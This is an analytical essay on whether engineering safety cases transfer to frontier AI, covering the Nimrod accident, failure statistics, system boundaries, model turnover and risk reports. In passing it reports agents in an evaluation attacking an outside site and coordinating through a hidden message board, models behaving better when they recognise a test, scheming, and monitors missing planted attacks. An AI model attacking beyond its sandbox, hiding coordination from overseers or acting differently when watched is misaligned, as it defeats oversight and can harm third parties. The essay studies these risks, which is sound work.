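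Practice has also changed since Feakins and colleagues published their criticism in March 2026. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage, and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The criticism fits the research of 2024 and 2025 better than it fits OpenAI's current stated process. But a review late in training can't undo a poor choice of data at the start.

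Feakins and colleagues offer an alternative sketch whose top claim is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". They support this claim by examining two dangers, deceptive behaviour and help with weapons of mass destruction, and dividing the controls for each into development, deployment and post-deployment. This is a useful template for where design evidence should go, but the evidence comes from published research and does not describe a specific, real model. The top claim also has no probability or time limit, so it would be harder to test than Buhl and colleagues' figure of one in ten million a year.

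### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had recently finished a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had missed the danger that led to the deaths. Many of the people involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that the aircraft was safe after decades of flying. Feakins and colleagues call this failure "paper safety".

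A regulator has to judge safety cases by the ones that companies actually write under pressure of time and money. Haddon-Cave believed that a careful safety case would have found the Nimrod's fire risk and prevented the accident, and he may well have been right. But his argument is a poor general defence of the method, because if a good safety case is by definition one that finds the hazard, no accident can count against safety cases.

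Evidence that these methods are widely used is easier to find than evidence that they work. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 figure that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in goal structuring notation, which presents the argument as a flow chart. The figure measures how widely engineers had adopted the notation. Buhl and colleagues concede that evidence is lacking, and a simple calculation shows why this is not surprising.

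Imagine an industry that has one disaster every ten years on average, and suppose that safety cases halve the rate. Over the next 30 years, the industry would expect three disasters without safety cases and 1.5 with them. If disasters occur independently, the chance of none at all is

$$e^{-3} \approx 5\% \text{ without safety cases}, \qquad e^{-1.5} \approx 22\% \text{ with them}.$$

A clean record for 30 years would be fairly good evidence that something had improved. But even if the rate had halved, the chance of such a record would be only about one in five. Technology, training and regulation would also have changed over those years, so nobody could be sure which change caused the improvement.

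Researchers could learn more, and much sooner, by studying what happens before an accident. They could insert known errors into safety cases and count how many reviewers find, or record how often writing a case leads engineers to change a design. These studies would show whether the method works as its supporters expect, though they wouldn't prove that safety cases save lives.

Supporters of the method also worry about paper safety. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) warns that safety cases risk becoming disconnected from the understanding people need to make responsible decisions. His view carries some weight because he helped develop Assurance 2.0, the method behind the external review of DeepMind's scheming case. He is particularly concerned that automation can produce fluent, consistent documents that nobody properly understands. Reviewers may not notice, because people often overestimate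 how well they understand a complex system until asked to explain it step by step.

Bloomfield proposes making understanding part of the safety case. An "Understanding Basis" would justify why the people involved know enough to make the decision, and each participant would write a "Personal Understanding Statement" for others to challenge. An executive approving an evaluation might have to explain how the sandbox connects to other systems and which finding would change her mind. OpenAI's leaders did not know about the agents' message board when they handled the July outage, and an exercise like this might have revealed what they were missing. Bloomfield describes the approach as work in progress, so it can't yet supply the missing evidence.

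The first premise is therefore true as worded, but it only weakly supports the conclusion. It is reasonable to think that writing and challenging a safety case helps people find gaps, but there isn't good evidence on how many accidents this prevents.

### Catastrophes have no failure rate

Objections to carrying over methods from other industries can apply to the structured argument, the numbers used in it, or operational assurance, and an objection that rules out one may not rule out the others. For example, the lack of failure data for catastrophes mainly undermines the numbers.

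Nuclear engineers, like AI developers, have few catastrophes to count, so they estimate the risk of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, for which they have long records. AI developers can measure some equivalent rates, such as how often a monitor misses a planted attack, but nobody has a comparable rate for how often a model will attempt something catastrophic.

A developer can avoid estimating that rate by assuming that the model will make an attempt, but safety then depends entirely on the safeguards. If the developer assumes one attempt a year and wants to meet the limit of one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues used, the safeguards would have to stop every one of about 30 million representative attacks in testing, by the formula for repeated trials. No developer could run such a test, so the developer still couldn't show that it meets the limit.

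Feakins and colleagues raise the related problem that if a deployment had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity of the harm would appear to be infinite. They suggest that the British rule of reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable" eases the difficulty, but it is hard to see how. With infinite harm, any precaution that lowered the probability at all would prevent infinite expected harm, so its cost could never be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The developer would have to take every such precaution, including not building the model. The rule is usable only after someone has put a finite value on the worst outcome.

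Engineers have long doubted that formal methods are practical even for much simpler software, which is a reason to be cautious about mathematical proof for frontier AI. *Embedded Agency as a lens on LLM systems* similarly questions whether strong assurance is possible for a system that nobody designed to be formally verifiable, and whether it would arrive in time.

Structured arguments can still carry over to frontier AI despite these problems, because engineers in other industries also accept qualitative arguments. Operational assurance can carry over too, because developers can measure the detection rates, response times and coverage it needs, and continued testing produces more of the missing data. Feakins and colleagues suggest that AI could have its own version of safety integrity levels. This might work for a monitor or a stop switch, whose failures people can count, but there isn't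 enough data to justify a level for the whole system.

### Where does the system end?

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) raises a more fundamental objection. Long is a doctoral student in the York safety assurance community, so he is criticising the transfer of methods from his own field. Safety engineers, Long explains, begin by drawing a boundary around the system, which should include whatever the designer is responsible for and leave out the environment. If the boundary is too small, the argument misses some risks, and if it is too large, the designer has to answer for risks that nobody in the company can control.

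Engineers then state the conditions in which the system is supposed to operate, called its operational design domain. For a driverless car, these could be dry roads, daylight and a speed below 50 kilometres an hour. Long argues that applying such steps to an advanced AI system immediately raises unsolved scientific problems. He identifies these problems with agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they reason about a world they are part of.

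OpenAI's record in 2026 shows how much can depend on where the system boundary is drawn. In June, Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The agents that attacked Hugging Face the following month were in a cyber evaluation, which did not count as coding traffic, so the figure could have been accurate without covering the most dangerous agents in the company. Those agents also worked together, which made the system larger than a diagram of one model in one sandbox would have shown.

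This objection weakens the structured argument, because a top claim has to specify a system and a setting before anybody can assess it. It also weakens operational assurance, because a coverage figure is only meaningful for the activities the company thought to include. Any probability in the case also applies only under the stated conditions.

A developer can reduce the problem by making a narrower safety claim. An agent that works on three code repositories, with fixed tools and no internet connection, operates under conditions that people can write down and check. Staff can treat any unexpected connection or message between agents as a sign that the system is operating outside those conditions, and stop it. A general-purpose assistant for millions of users has no such list of conditions, which makes Long's objection much harder to answer.

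### A system that may recognise the test

Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI governance* points out that older forms of approval assume that the system under review will not manipulate the review. That assumption holds for a pressure valve, which behaves the same whether or not an inspector is watching. The article cites simulated experiments by Anthropic in which models behaved less harmfully when they described the scenario as an evaluation than when they regarded it as real. It rightly adds that such results are not evidence of how models routinely behave.

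Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that future models need to hold human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them, according to The Indian Express' *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay*. An ordinary test is a poor way to check this, because a model that recognises the test will assume somebody is supervising it.

Some engineered products do behave differently when tested, however. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. Checking a system in normal use is also a good response to test recognition in AI, but it is less reliable for AI than for cars. People wrote Volkswagen's software to detect a particular procedure, whereas a capable model may work out for itself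 which sessions are tests, including new tests that its developers thought were realistic.

The objection therefore weakens the case for relying on numbers that come from observing a model's behaviour, and for relying on operational checks to the extent that they depend on the model's behaviour or written reasoning. It applies much less to a drill that measures whether the central stop switch halts a model within 35 seconds, provided that the model cannot interfere with the switch. The structured argument can account for the problem by including the claim that the model cannot tell tests from real use, with test recognition as a defeater, but the developer still has to find evidence for that claim.

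The analogy with chemical and nuclear safety is weakest when it comes to adversaries. Long notes that safety assurance usually concentrates on intended use and leaves adversaries out. Feakins and colleagues add that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, and that engineers have found it difficult to transfer the method between them. A developer worried about a deceptive model would do better to borrow from security, where testers assume that an intelligent opponent is looking for a way through. OpenAI already does something similar by having teams of its strongest models try to escape from its research environment.

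### Ten models in three years

A nuclear plant may run for decades with much of the same equipment, which gives its operators time to learn how that equipment fails. Frontier developers replace their models within months. If an important event occurs at random, a developer needs about three years without one to be 95% confident that it happens less than once a year. At the estimated pace of one major model every 110 days, the developer would have released about ten models by then.

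The objection applies most strongly to numerical estimates, since most of a monitor's record may come from models that have since been replaced. Frequent planted tests can provide a new estimate of the detection rate fairly quickly, but they cannot replace years of experience with rare failures.

Some safeguards depend much less on the model. A network rule that blocks all but a few addresses does the same job for each new model, so developers can accumulate data on its reliability. A new model may be better at getting around the rule, so the developer still has to repeat the attacks on the rule, but years of data on crashes and mistaken settings remain useful. This is a reason to prefer simple safeguards that can stay unchanged from one model to the next.

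Large developers can also collect operating experience in parallel. If 36 similar computing clusters each run for a month, they provide three years of combined operation. But the clusters probably share software, so a fault that appears only after a year, or only with a new model, could affect all 36 without showing up in that month.

A structured argument can expire and be replaced by a new version, so rapid change does not weaken it. Rapid change makes operational assurance more necessary, but also more expensive, because staff have to repeat in weeks what a chemical plant might do once a year.

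### Reasoning towards approval

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that developers should make safety cases the main thing they publish. He argues that this would have "bad epistemic effects", meaning that people would reason worse about danger. He prefers a risk report, which reviews the evidence about a company's current and near-future level of catastrophic risk, whichever way the evidence points.

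Greenblatt expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce bad safety cases, and to make employees less likely to look for evidence of risk. He also doubts that the absence of a convincing case would lead to strong action. He still thinks developers could include a safety case in a risk report for others to criticise, and that they should admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety.

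The Nimrod safety case supports Greenblatt's first worry, since the people who wrote it started from the belief that the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave recommended a similar change of emphasis in 2009, when he proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases". According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence and other authorities reviewed and rejected the idea. Feakins and colleagues reply to Greenblatt that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, so his criticism applies to bad practice. That describes the standard fairly, but Greenblatt is predicting what companies will do, and a company under commercial pressure may well fall short of the standard.

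OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence for his second worry. The company had found a reason to think the model was unsafe. It is still uncertain whether a developer would give up a release merely because it had failed to prove that a model was safe.

Changing the document's name or format would not be enough. Anthropic publishes risk reports of roughly the kind that Greenblatt wants, and METR still found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. In both formats, the company that selects the evidence also has an interest in the conclusion.

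Safety cases benefit from having someone assigned to argue against them. DeepMind's researchers were willing to criticise their own scheming case, but the outside reviewers still doubled the list of defeaters. For every important release, a developer could have a second team write a counter-case and publish it alongside the safety case. If publication would help attackers, the developer could give both to an assessor instead.

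Greenblatt's objection applies to the structured argument and to any numbers that come from the authors' own judgement. Operational assurance is less vulnerable to it once a company has set its limits and assigned others to measure against them. For example, if a monitor has missed 24 of 200 planted attacks, a manager cannot change that count by writing persuasively about it.
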